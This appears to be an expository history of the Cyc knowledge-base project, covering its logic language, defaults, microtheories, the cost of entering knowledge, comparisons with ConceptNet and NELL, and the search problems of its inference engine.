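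Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the trouble with "every" by comparing "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king and they do not share one mother. Logic separates the two by the order of its quantifiers. If y stands for any Swede:

- ∃x ∀y King(x, y): there is some x who is king of every y.
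- ∀y ∃x Mother(x, y): for every y there is some x who is y's mother.

A program that confused the two could conclude that all Swedes are siblings.

The team therefore moved to first-order logic, which can express both sentences, and added some features of higher-order logic, in which variables can also stand for relations. That lets an author write a rule about relations in general:

∀R [Transitive(R) → ∀x ∀y ∀z (R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z))]

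If a transitive relation links x to y and y to z, it also links x to z. Someone who later adds "taller than" or "ancestor of" only has to mark it as transitive. Without higher-order logic, each such relation needs its own copy of the rule.

Cyc's move from a frame language to a more expressive one led to a large rewrite around 1990, in which the team lost some of its earlier work. The new language also made reasoning slower, and no program can be sure of finding everything that follows from statements in a language that expressive. Lenat accepted these drawbacks because the frame language could not express much of what Cyc needed, and entering more knowledge would not have fixed that.

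### Defaults and exceptions

Cyc's first assertions carried certainty factors, much as MYCIN's rules did. Lenat came to see them as a trap. Nobody knows whether the chance of seeing someone's nose but not their heart is 0.99982 or 0.9997, but people building expert systems still adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule outrank another. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, nobody could have kept the rankings sensible.

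In the new scheme most assertions were true only by default. Take three:

- Birds can fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins cannot fly.

If Cyc has only the fact that Pingu is a bird, it concludes that Pingu can fly. When somebody adds that Pingu is a penguin, Cyc has arguments for and against that conclusion. It compares the arguments, and an author can decide between them by asserting that the rule about birds is less reliable than the rule about penguins. Cyc then withdraws its earlier conclusion.

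Ordinary logic cannot do this, and a contradiction does far more damage there. "Pingu can fly" implies "Pingu can fly or Paris is in Japan". Combined with "Pingu cannot fly", that implies Paris is in Japan. The same two steps can prove any statement, so a single mistake among a million assertions could make all of them useless.

CycL lets authors mark an assertion as true without exception, but few everyday assertions qualify. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that everyone has a mother who is an older person must have exceptions, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people.

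In a Nautilus article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, David Auerbach argues that exceptions created a snowballing burden for Cyc's programmers. "Cats have four legs" needs amending for injured cats and perhaps for mutants. The burden was real, but defaults make it lighter than this suggests. The rule about cats can stay as it is, and one assertion that animals can lose limbs in accidents also covers dogs and horses. Someone still has to write each exception that doesn't follow from a general fact. Defaults also leave the qualification problem from expert systems partly unsolved, since Cyc treats Pingu as an ordinary bird until someone adds facts about penguins.

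### When two defaults conflict

Sometimes two defaults conflict and neither is obviously the exception. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott gave the best-known case in 1986, the Yale shooting problem. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots a woman called Freda in the head. A program has one default that a loaded gun stays loaded and another that a living person stays alive. It also has a rule that anyone shot in the head with a loaded gun dies.

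People immediately conclude that Freda is dead. But the program can also reason that Freda stayed alive, as living people normally do, so the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. Each conclusion violates one default assumption, so the program can't choose between them by counting exceptions.

R. V. Guha, who worked with Lenat on Cyc's design, proposed to break the tie by looking for causes. Cyc has an assertion that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, so it has a possible explanation for Freda's death. If it has no explanation for how the gun became unloaded, it should choose the story in which Freda dies.

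The philosopher B. Jack Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, objected that this fix works only while Cyc lacks the relevant knowledge. Once someone enters the true and useful fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun, both changes have a possible cause and the tie returns.

The objection defeats Guha's rule as stated, though a stricter rule might survive it. Cyc could require some evidence that a cause actually occurred, and the story mentions a shot but not anyone removing bullets. Still, Copeland's example counts against the hope that such problems would disappear as the knowledge base grew, because here adding knowledge makes the answer worse until somebody improves the method.

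### Microtheories

Defaults work for rules with a few exceptions, but they are clumsy for situations in which most of the usual rules fail. The assertion about noses holds only if the observer is awake and sighted and there is enough light, and the same is true of thousands of other assertions.

Early versions of Cyc kept all assertions in one pool, so its developers had to make each assertion as independent of context as they could. Later they divided the pool into microtheories, bundles of assertions that hold only within a stated context. Each microtheory lists once the assumptions that all its assertions share. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of microtheories, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and shopping in a supermarket.

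One microtheory can contain "You can usually see people's noses" while another, about total darkness, contains "You cannot see anything". The two do not conflict because when Cyc copies an assertion into another microtheory, it must add any assumption that the second one does not share. In the dark, the assertion about noses becomes "If there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses", which is true there as well. In the same way, Cyc could hold assertions about vampires for use in fiction without concluding that vampires are real.

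Microtheories form a hierarchy, and each inherits from the more general ones above it. Cyc can also infer what is true in a context that nobody has written. Given the dates of Socrates' birth and death, it can infer that he is alive in a context set in 420 BC and dead in one set in 1995.

The team also used microtheories to handle some very old philosophical problems. They wrote several partial theories of time, space and causality, each in its own microtheory, rather than looking for one correct theory of each. Together these covered the common cases. This was a sensible way to make progress without waiting for philosophers to agree, but the program or its user still has to choose the right context for each question. The program that diagnosed measles in a rusty car was in effect using the wrong context, one in which everything is a patient.

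### The melted statue and the friends of Lenat

Two early mistakes show how well additions to Cyc could generalise. In the first, which the journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2001, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Cyc's developers had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, and Cyc applied this to the statue. They had not thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

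Cyc lacked a distinction between what a thing is made of and what makes it that kind of thing. Adding an assertion that melted statues are not statues would fix this one answer, but Cyc would still be wrong about melted bells and keys. A better repair is to add a category for everything whose identity depends on its shape, such as statues, bells and keys. By 1995 Cyc had an assertion close to this, that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

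This repair generalises well, and Cyc's categories were a good tool for making it, but somebody first had to notice the wrong answer. The repair also still needs some refinement, because a statue that has lost its arms is still a statue.

In 1991, Scientific American reported that Cyc had mistakenly inferred that all human beings were friends of Doug Lenat, because everyone in its knowledge base was. Its facts about friendship were correct, but it lacked knowledge about its own knowledge, namely that it had records of these people because Lenat's team had entered them, and that they were not a fair sample of humanity.

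An assertion that nobody has more than a few thousand friends would block this conclusion for Lenat and for everyone else. But if most of the people entered later were famous, Cyc could make the same mistake about fame. A general fix would have to record how each group of examples got into the knowledge base and discount any feature that might have affected their selection. CycL can express such statements because it allows assertions about assertions. But somebody also has to work out which features those are, which requires statistics as much as common sense. The statue was an easier case because one missing category explained the error.

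### Whether a poor ontology matters

Copeland thought Cyc's categories were too careless. Lenat and Guha had defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so that gold is the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on. Two sets with the same members are the same set, so if all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's gold teeth, the substance gold would be identical to the set of those teeth.

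The same paper gives a more practical example. If gold is valuable, then a brass buckle would have been valuable had it been gold. People constantly draw conclusions like this. The conclusion about the buckle does not follow from the statement that every existing piece of gold is valuable, because the buckle is not one of those pieces. Copeland predicted that such shortcuts would do little harm while Cyc was small but would disrupt it as it grew.

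Lenat wrote in a 2022 essay that a poor ontology only makes the knowledge base longer. At a conference in Tokyo in 1986, he had seen the ontology of a Japanese project, Electronic Dictionary Research. It first divided things into those with souls and those without, and put large trees in the first group and small trees in the second. Stating that trees need water therefore took two rules, where Cyc needed one, which Lenat considered "no big deal."

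He was right about the trees, where both rules are true and the only loss is some extra typing. But the typing can multiply. If an ontology splits trees in three unrelated ways and has no category for trees in general, one fact may need eight copies, and an author who corrects it has to find them all. The definition of gold is a different kind of fault because it leads to wrong answers to some questions and no answer to others, and adding more assertions of the same kind does not repair it. Few outsiders have been able to examine the full system, so there is no good public test of Copeland's prediction.

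There is better evidence that the structure was hard for people to use. Someone who worked briefly on Cyc recalled professional botanists puzzling over how to express what they knew. When they could not agree, they asked Lenat, who would think for a while, perhaps draw on a whiteboard, and give them the right representation. This worked for a small team that could consult him in person.

In 2010, Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran published a study of the usability of ResearchCyc, the version of Cyc that Cycorp gave to researchers. By then it had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down the hierarchy. The most general one, BaseKB, was listed as the direct parent of every other, including those that already inherited from it through several steps. The clothing microtheory, for example, inherited from BaseKB through the microtheory for artifacts and then the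 one for artifact vocabulary, but it was also linked to BaseKB directly. These extra links made it hard for newcomers to see the real structure.

Choosing the right microtheory for an assertion could easily take several minutes, even for a trained ontologist who knew Cyc well. If someone chose hastily and put "people take off their shoes indoors" in too general a microtheory, Cyc would apply it to offices and supermarkets. If the microtheory was too specific, Cyc wouldn't find the assertion when asked a question that depended on it, such as one about visiting a friend in Japan.

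## What it cost to get knowledge into the machine

Someone had to work out what each assertion should be before anyone could choose a microtheory for it. Lenat hoped Cyc would save the builders of expert systems much of this work. He told the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018 that a shared store of common sense might make each new system ten or even a hundred times cheaper.

### From an interview to a working rule

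The complaint that supplying knowledge is a bottleneck goes back to DENDRAL. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, one DENDRAL function returned atomic weights, and the programmers had to edit it whenever they needed a new element. Moving such facts into separate lists made them easy to change, but somebody still had to supply them, and by 1970 the team saw this as the bottleneck. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, found that most later authors credited the idea to Feigenbaum's 1977 paper or to a 1983 textbook that Lenat co-edited.

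A knowledge engineer usually began with textbooks and a first interview, then agreed with the expert on which problems the program should solve and which concepts it needed. MYCIN's builders thought this early stage was the hardest. After it, they went round a loop:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that the program still handles them properly.
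4. If it doesn't, the engineer discusses the failures with the expert and returns to step 1.
5. If it does, the expert tries new cases until one goes wrong.
6. They return to step 1, and stop only when a substantial number of new cases cause no trouble.

Typing a rule into MYCIN was quick, but testing it took much longer. In a 1974 example, the user enters a rule in near-English: if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. MYCIN asks for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program splits "gram-negative rod" into two conditions, prints the rule back and asks for approval. For testing, the team eventually built a library of old cases that it could run overnight.

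Lenat and colleagues gave an example of the problems that testing reveals. Suppose a program uses the rule that a patient has a symptom if the patient says yes when the doctor asks about it. The rule fails when a patient lies. The engineer can add an exception for things people lie about, but then has to list them (such as illegal drugs and insanity in the family) and revise the list as society changes.

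Cyc was supposed to find such exceptions by itself. If it has general assertions that people can misunderstand a question, may not want to tell the truth and sometimes misremember, it can apply all of them to the doctor's question. The same assertions would help with every other rule about asking people things, which is how Lenat expected a large knowledge base to make new rules easier to write. The qualification problem remained, because the patient might be deaf or the room might be noisy, and the paper conceded that one could always go a level deeper.

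### Why experts could not just write it down

Experts mostly use what they know without putting it into words. Vlaanderen points out that some of it comes to mind only when a particular case requires it, so an interviewer who doesn't know which case to raise will never hear about it. Experts also rarely explain their work to someone who knows nothing. Even teachers assume that their students share some vocabulary and a great deal of common sense, but an expert system starts with neither.

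MYCIN's specialists could not always write a rule in isolation. Some found it hard to choose a certainty factor without comparing the new rule with similar ones, and sometimes they needed to understand how the inference engine would apply the rule.

Some experts also had little reason to help. In university projects, the expert was a colleague who got credit in the published paper, but companies sometimes built expert systems to replace the people they were interviewing.

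Software made acquiring knowledge only a little easier. A program called TEIRESIAS was meant to let specialists correct MYCIN's rules themselves, but they never routinely used the full program. Vlaanderen reviewed about thirty such tools and concluded that knowledge acquisition still seemed to be a bottleneck.

Common sense is hard to write down because people use it without noticing, even though every member of Cyc's staff was already an expert in it. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the US defence research agency DARPA, gives the example "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York." Readers understand that the speaker was flying and don't notice that they have ruled out a flying canyon.

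Cyc's developers used short texts to identify knowledge that writers leave unstated. One early text was a three-sentence encyclopedia entry on coke, the fuel. After encoding its contents, they wrote down about ten assumptions behind it, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that industry runs a process because the products are worth more than the materials. They were surprised by how many of these assumptions concerned economics and human motivation.

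Some entries made later ones easier to add. The developers first described irrigation in detail, then moved most of the description up to the general concept of transporting something. After that, they could add evaporation, moving clouds and rain quickly, because each is a kind of transport with its own starting point, destination and source of energy. Lenat's plan depended on earlier entries saving work like this throughout the knowledge base.

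### Cyc's size and labour

No complete public accounts exist for Cyc, so its figures have to come from scattered statements. Lenat published the 1995 figures for assertions and labour, and the 1995 dollar figure comes from Cycorp. The 2017 totals come from the University of Mannheim's lecture slides, *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025). *Obituary for Cyc* supplies the other rows, which Liu compiled from papers, talks and press reports.

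| Date | Assertions | Person-years so far | Dollars so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | no figure | no figure |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | $100 million |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2017 | 21 million | 1,000 | $120 million |
| 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

The number of assertions hardly changed in the early 1990s because the team was re-entering its knowledge in the new logical language. The number of concepts still doubled, from about 50,000 to 100,000.

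Cycorp's figure of $100 million is hard to believe as the cost of Cyc alone. It comes to $1 million per person-year and would leave only $20 million for the next 900 person-years. Lenat said in 2018 that member companies gave MCC $40 million to $50 million a year, but that money also paid for work on databases, data storage and user interfaces. Cycorp may have included some of this shared spending in its figure.

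The last two rows aren't consistent with each other either. Cycorp would have needed about 200 full-time people to add 1,000 person-years between 2017 and 2022, which is a lot for a small company. By another count, the labour had already reached 2,000 person-years by 2017, so the slides probably understate it. The final totals are the best available, but they are round numbers and depend on what Lenat and Cycorp chose to disclose.

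### What one assertion cost

With a working year of 2,000 hours and Liu's average of $100,000 per person-year, an hour of work on Cyc cost about $50. That makes it possible to compare the published figures for time with those for money:

| Figure | What it covers | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat's estimate for one rule | Working out the knowledge, writing the rule, debugging and testing | 80 minutes | $67 |
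| Average to 1995 | All labour divided by all hand-written assertions | 12 minutes | $10 |
| Average to 2022 | All labour divided by all assertions | 8 minutes | $6.70 |
| Liu's rate for 1990–2010 | Spending per assertion in those years | 6 minutes | $5 |
| Liu's rate after 2015 | Spending per assertion in those years | 50 seconds | $0.70 |

The 80-minute and 8-minute figures can both be right, because they cover different kinds of entries. At 80 minutes each, 2,000 person-years would produce at most 3 million rules, so at least 27 million of Cyc's 30 million assertions must have taken less time. Many are simple facts, such as "surgeons are doctors", which take far less thought than a general rule with exceptions.

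The $6.70 is the 8-minute average expressed in dollars, since $200 million is exactly 2,000 person-years at $100,000 each. It is therefore not independent evidence for the 8 minutes.

Liu's two rates are harder to reconcile with the total. If no assertion cost more than $5, all 30 million would have cost at most $150 million, so Cycorp must have spent much of the money in years the two rates don't cover, or one of the numbers is wrong. The totals for 2017 and 2022 don't show a fall in the cost per assertion either. Between those dates, Cycorp spent $80 million on 9 million assertions, or about $9 each. Liu plotted more data points than these, but the sevenfold drop is too uncertain to rely on.

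Even a real drop would not mean that Cyc had got better at acquiring common sense. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu considers whether the growing knowledge base had made entry easier, but also suggests that the later assertions were easier to write because many covered business rules that clients had already written down. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) supports the second explanation. For each commercial job, staff interviewed the client's experts and went through its documents, much as knowledge engineers had done in the 1970s.

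The 8-minute average is a rough estimate of the time spent on each of Cyc's stored assertions, perhaps to within a factor of two. Lenat's 80 minutes is a better estimate of the time needed to write another general rule about everyday life, because it includes the thinking and testing. The $0.70 figure is not a usable estimate for common-sense knowledge.

### How many assertions would be enough

Lenat's estimates of the total work changed much more than his estimates of the time each piece would take. The 1985 plan allowed one person-day per paragraph for 30,000 encyclopedia articles, most of them one paragraph long, which comes to 150 person-years. Another early estimate, quoted in the University of Mannheim slides, was 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. That allows nearly three hours per rule, so the estimate was too low mainly because it included too few rules.

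By 1991 Lenat and Feigenbaum were expecting a finished Cyc to need about a million concepts. They had collected several estimates that seemed to agree:

- The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each, which gives 900,000.
- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, took 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 and assumed four new concepts an hour, which gives 800,000.
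- The Japanese dictionary project put an educated speaker's vocabulary at about 200,000 words. This gives a million if each word stands for about five concepts.
- A brain was thought to have a trillion cells. If each cell handles the step between one pair of concepts, that is enough for a million concepts, which form about a trillion pairs.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each calculation depends on a number nobody had measured. Minsky's hours are also too high. Twenty-one years contain about 184,000 hours, including sleep, and counting 16 waking hours a day would lower the estimate to roughly 490,000 concepts. The usual modern count of 86 billion neurons lowers the brain estimate to about 290,000.

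A concept also needs several assertions to be useful. Cyc had about ten per concept in 1995, and at that rate a million concepts would need 10 million assertions. Scientific American had reported the same figure in 1991 as the level at which the knowledge pump would start. Lenat may have calculated it this way, but the article gave only the figure.

Other estimates from the project were far higher. According to *Obituary for Cyc*, the team thought around 1990 that its first million assertions covered 0.1 percent of common sense, and that the knowledge pump would need 10 to 50 percent. That implies a billion assertions for all of common sense, and 100 million to 500 million to start the pump. In 2001 Lenat put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions, apparently without explaining how he arrived at that number. By 2018, when Cyc already had more than 20 million assertions, he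 spoke of "millions, maybe tens of millions" of shared rules.

These differences greatly change the amount of labour required. At 80 minutes per rule, 10 million rules would take about 6,700 person-years and 100 million would take about 67,000. Even at 8 minutes each, 100 million assertions would take more than three times the labour Cyc ever received.

Nobody could calculate what fraction of common sense Cyc covered, because nobody had a complete list of common sense. Counting assertions doesn't help much, since the count depends partly on how concisely people wrote them, as Cyc's rules about occupations showed.

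In 1985, Lenat and colleagues had proposed a more useful measure, the number of new common-sense concepts that each new encyclopedia article required. At the time, the average article required dozens. They guessed that this would fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand, and said that if it didn't, they might have to reorganise the knowledge to stop it "continuing to explode". A fall would have been evidence that the supply of new concepts was running out, at least for encyclopedia articles, though it would not have shown how many were needed in total.

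The team stopped using the encyclopedia as its target while still far short of that number. In 2016 Lenat still spoke to MIT Technology Review of "the doneness of Cyc", and said that most of what was left to add was in specialist fields. Outsiders could not check this because there was no longer a measure like the one from 1985.

### Volunteers and automatic collection

Lenat hoped the public would enter much of Cyc's knowledge. In 2001 he predicted that people on the internet would enter 10 million assertions during 2002 and that Cyc would reach 100 million by 2007. The only effort to collect knowledge from the public that Liu could find was FACTory, an online game that Cycorp launched in 2005. It showed players a statement, and they marked it as true, false or nonsensical, or said they didn't know. They scored points for agreeing with the majority. Lenat said that some people played for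 50 hours a month, but Liu found no figure for how much usable knowledge the game produced. Players could check a statement in seconds, but they couldn't add an exception that Cycorp's staff had missed.

Open Mind Common Sense, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened to the public in 2000, let volunteers contribute knowledge in ordinary English instead of having to learn a logical language. Within about two years, thousands of people had contributed more than 400,000 statements. Judges who checked a sample found most of the statements true and sensible, but about one in ten wrong or useless. That is a lot of material for the money, and a program can filter out some of the errors by asking several volunteers about the same statement.

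More was lost in turning English into something a program could use. ConceptNet, a network built from these statements, links short phrases with a small set of relations. "You are likely to find a knife in a kitchen" becomes a link from "knife" to "kitchen" labeled "at location". The link does not record whether most knives are in kitchens or most kitchens contain knives. CycL can express that difference and can limit the statement to a context, but someone has to do the work of encoding those details.

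ConceptNet had about 1.6 million links in 2004 and 21 million by 2017, when Cyc had the same number of assertions. The comparison overstates how much of ConceptNet is about how the world works, since most of its later links came from the online dictionary Wiktionary and concern the meanings and relations of words in many languages.

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University removed most of the human labour. Its Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, began collecting facts from the web in January 2010. The researchers gave it several hundred categories and relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Given a few cities, for instance, NELL could find phrases that often appear next to their names, such as "mayor of", and use them to find more cities. People occasionally corrected the results.

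After 67 days NELL had about 242,000 beliefs, and the group estimated that 74 percent were correct. Accuracy fell from about 90 percent for beliefs added in the first third of the period to 57 percent for those added in the last third. NELL learned from its own conclusions, so mistakes could spread. It classed "Internet cookies" as baked goods and then, because people write about deleting both cookies and files, classed files as baked goods too.

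By 2018, according to Gunning, NELL had 120 million beliefs, four times Cyc's final total. Each had a confidence score, but only a few million had high scores. Many true beliefs were also incomplete. Gunning's example is that the Toronto Maple Leafs, an ice hockey team, won the Stanley Cup. They won it in 1967 and in other years, but without a date a program can't use the belief to work out who holds the cup now.

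Errors matter much more when a program combines facts than when a person looks up one fact and can judge the answer. If each belief has a 74 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, three beliefs are all correct only about 41 percent of the time (0.74³), compared with 97 percent for assertions that are 99 percent accurate. Gunning concluded that systems like NELL generally lacked the understanding to go beyond simple lookup, so their much cheaper knowledge was a poor substitute for the kind Cyc's inference engine needed.

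## Drawing conclusions from millions of statements

Cyc's developers checked assertions by hand so that a program could safely combine them, but the inference engine still had to find the few that were relevant to a given question. By 2016, Cyc had 21.7 million assertions, compared with a few hundred rules in MYCIN.

### How a theorem prover answers a question

A general theorem prover is an inference engine that works on any set of logical statements, whatever their subject. Lenat and Marcus describe a situation in which a parent sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether the parent is smiling. Call the parent Ann and the daughter Beth. The prover has those facts and six rules of thumb:

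- Rule 1: people smile when something makes them happy.
- Rule 2: people are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something important.
- Rule 3: people love their children.
- Rule 4: a daughter is a child.
- Rule 5: a first step is an important achievement.
- Rule 6: anyone who sees an event knows who did what.

The prover can use backward chaining, as MYCIN did. Because the rules contain variables, it also needs unification, which means finding substitutions that make two expressions identical. The search runs like this:

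1. The goal is smiles(Ann). Rule 1 can conclude smiles(x) for any x. The two expressions are identical if x is Ann, so the new goal is happy(Ann).
2. Rule 2 replaces this with two goals: find some y whom Ann loves, and show that Ann learned of an important achievement by y.
3. Rule 3 replaces loves(Ann, y) with child(y, Ann), and rule 4 replaces that with daughter(y, Ann).
4. This unifies with the stored fact daughter(Beth, Ann), so y is Beth.
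5. Rules 5 and 6 settle the remaining goal, because Ann saw Beth's first step.

Lenat and Marcus use a variant called resolution. To prove that the parent is smiling, the prover assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. If the other statements are true, the assumption must be false.

Either way, the conclusion is only as reliable as the rules. Small error rates compound along a chain, as they did for NELL's beliefs. A chain of 100 rules that each hold 99 percent of the time, with independent exceptions, would hold only 37 percent of the time. Real chains do better because many steps, such as rule 4, have no exceptions.

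### Combinatorial explosion

With only six rules, the prover had almost no alternatives to try. In a large knowledge base, it would also find rules about people who smile for photographs, at jokes or to be polite, and each would lead to further goals.

Suppose b rules apply to every goal. After one step there are b lines of reasoning. Each can continue in b ways, so there are b² lines after two steps and b^d after d steps, an exponential growth called the combinatorial explosion.

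| Rules per step (b) | Steps (d) | Paths (b^d) | Time at a million paths per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| 10 | 20 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 | about 3 million years |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 second |

If ten rules apply at each step, a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. This limited what the parallel hardware of Japan's Fifth Generation project could achieve. Cutting the choices from ten to two makes the 20-step search easy. Real searches are less regular. Many paths end early, and others never end because a rule such as "x is in z if x is in y and y is in z" can keep applying to its own results.

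More knowledge can therefore make reasoning harder. DENDRAL's rules eliminated candidates from a fixed list, so each rule left less to search. Many of Cyc's rules instead provide another way to reach a goal, so adding them can increase b. Lenat and Feigenbaum used DENDRAL to argue that knowledge replaces search, but their argument applies to a knowledge base like Cyc's only if the program can also identify which knowledge to ignore.

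Cyc often could not draw conclusions from its millions of statements. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) gives the example of asking Cyc which kinds of event occur during a birthday party. Cyc had a physics rule that when something absorbs light and enters an excited state, the excitation is part of the absorption. Because the rule concluded that one kind of event was part of another, it matched the form of the question, and the engine could then check whether a birthday party was a kind of light absorption.

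Under another rule, whatever is in a city is also in the state that contains the city. When asked what was inside a leaf cell, the engine could apply this rule and look for the cell's political subdivisions. Cyc restricted the kinds of things each relation could apply to, but many restrictions were too general to help. For example, the physics rule accepted any kind of situation, including a birthday party.

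Sharma and his co-authors worked at Cycorp, so this is good evidence that search was still a serious problem three decades into the project. By then the knowledge base included nearly 100,000 rules that combine two relations to conclude a third. Facts also added to the choices in the search. To find something that a particular person bought, the engine might have to consider every event in which that person took part.

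### Expressive, fast or complete

An ideal reasoning system would have an expressive language, answer quickly, and be complete, meaning that it finds everything that follows from its statements. No system can have all of these in general, so designers have to decide what to give up:

| Given up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | A simple knowledge graph, which stores links between things | It can find every answer quickly, but cannot state "every Swede has a mother" |
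| Speed | A general prover for first-order logic | It eventually finds a proof if there is one, perhaps after millions of years |
| Completeness | Cyc | It can state almost anything and often answers quickly, but misses some answers |

Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque showed in 1984 that a small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much slower. They studied a simple language for describing categories and asked how hard it was to tell whether one description was a special case of another. A description could combine several categories, state that someone has at least one child, or state that all of someone's friends are doctors. A program could compare two such descriptions part by part, in time that grew at most with the square of their length.

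They then let descriptions restrict a relation, so that one could refer to "friends who have a child" and not just "friends". This made the comparison, in the worst case, at least as hard as checking that a logical formula is always true, and all known methods for that can take exponential time.

To see why, suppose two things are true of Ann:

- All her friends who have a child are doctors.
- All her friends whose children are all lawyers are doctors.

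It follows that all her friends are doctors. The first statement covers friends with children. The second covers friends without any, since someone with no children has no child who isn't a lawyer. A program that only compares the descriptions part by part misses this conclusion, because reaching it requires considering friends with and without children separately. Each further distinction of this kind can double the number of cases, so 20 distinctions can produce more than a million cases.

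CycL can express all of this and far more, so Cyc's designers could not avoid the worst case by finding a better algorithm for the whole language. But Brachman and Levesque's result is only about that worst case. People rarely write descriptions that require a million separate cases, and a program may quickly handle the descriptions they do write.

A stronger limit is undecidability. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, in every case, whether a conclusion follows from a given set of first-order statements. A systematic prover will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't, so a user who is still waiting can't tell whether a proof exists. Higher-order logic, in its standard interpretation, has the further limit that no proof method can prove everything that follows.

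This rules out a perfect reasoner for CycL, but not a program that is right whenever it answers, answers nearly every question people care about, and gives up on the rest. It also does not explain why Cyc was slow. A search with ten choices at each of 20 steps is finite, so a program could in principle finish it, but nobody could wait for the result.

Many other projects used simpler languages to gain speed. Lenat and Marcus dismissed these as "baby-talk" because they cannot express much of what people ordinarily write and say. But reasoning efficiently in a more expressive language was hard. *Structural and Network-based Methods for Knowledge-based Systems* (Sharma, 2011) reports that researchers could build efficient first-order reasoning systems only for small and medium-sized knowledge bases, and only by carefully tuning the methods by hand.

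### Two levels and a thousand modules

Lenat's team first looked for a fast general method of reasoning in higher-order logic. Lenat later called this search a trap, because such a method probably doesn't exist. The team escaped it by separating what Cyc's statements mean from how the program reasons with them.

People write Cyc's assertions in CycL at a readable level, which Lenat's team called the Epistemological Level. A fast level, the Heuristic Level, can hold the same knowledge in several other forms. Each form suits one or more reasoning modules, which are programs that solve a particular kind of problem much faster than a general prover could.

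To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to search for a chain of places, from Austin to Texas, from Texas to the United States and so on. Cyc has a module for transitive relations, such as being inside a place, which works out all the pairs in advance and then looks up "Austin, Milky Way". For 50 places, each inside the next, it stores 1,225 pairs instead of 49 links, using more memory to save time. Cyc had 817 transitive relations by 2016, so this method was useful in many fields.

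Other modules were much narrower. One applied the quadratic formula, and another balanced chemical equations. Some handled only a single relation.

Cycorp kept many details of how the modules worked together secret, but Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues (2007), in *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*, describe three main parts of the control program:

- The Strategist keeps track of time and memory, and stops the search if it exceeds a limit.
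- The Tactician chooses what to do next, such as splitting a question in two or looking up a fact.
- The Worker carries out that choice.

The Tactician usually selected steps that would produce few further possibilities. It could also run "Magic Wand" tactics, which almost always failed but were fast enough to be worth trying.

The modules shared partial results through a workspace called a blackboard, a design that the speech-recognition program Hearsay-II had used in the 1970s. If someone asked how much oxygen a reaction needs, the chemistry module could balance the equation and post the result, leaving the arithmetic to another module. At each stage, Cyc used the most efficient module that could make progress, then checked what remained. It stopped when it had an answer or reached its limits.

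Taylor and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to make the Tactician's choices. They trained small neural networks on 382 questions and tested them on 381 others. They scored each network by the number of steps it needed to reach a first answer, plus a large penalty for each question that only Cyc's usual Tactician could answer. After 14 rounds of selection, the best networks in all three runs beat the usual Tactician, which Cyc's programmers had tuned for years. The learned version still took more computer time because it ran outside the inference engine.

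The test left out every question that required Cyc to use a rule to turn one problem into another, as the prover did at nearly every step about Ann. The explosion is worst for those questions. The result is good evidence that the programmers had not found the best order for Cyc's simpler steps, but little evidence about long chains of rules.

Sharma and colleagues worked on these harder cases. For each rule, they collected examples in which it had worked and used a program to learn what the examples had in common. From 1,900 such examples, the program learned that the rule about cities and states works for geographical regions, so Cyc could leave the leaf cell until last. They also trained a statistical model to estimate which subproblems Cyc was likely to solve, based on features such as their depth in the search. On thousands of questions, these methods cut reasoning time by about a factor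 of ten.

That is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise wait ten minutes. In the simple model with ten choices per step, a one-off saving of that size lets the search go one step deeper. But if better ordering removes bad choices at every step, it effectively lowers b, and the saving grows with the length of the chain.

### Switching off the general prover

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort for problems no module could solve. By 2007, Cycorp had noticed that the system ran faster without the prover, and in 2010 it switched the prover off. In a note to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that more than a million consecutive questions had reached the prover and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. He said the only effect of removing it was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

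Those million failures are weaker evidence against Cyc than they seem, because the prover received only the unusually hard questions that every other module had failed to answer. Many probably had no answer in the knowledge base, in which case a prover may search until somebody stops it. Cyc also still chained rules together after 2010, as the 2016 birthday party example shows.

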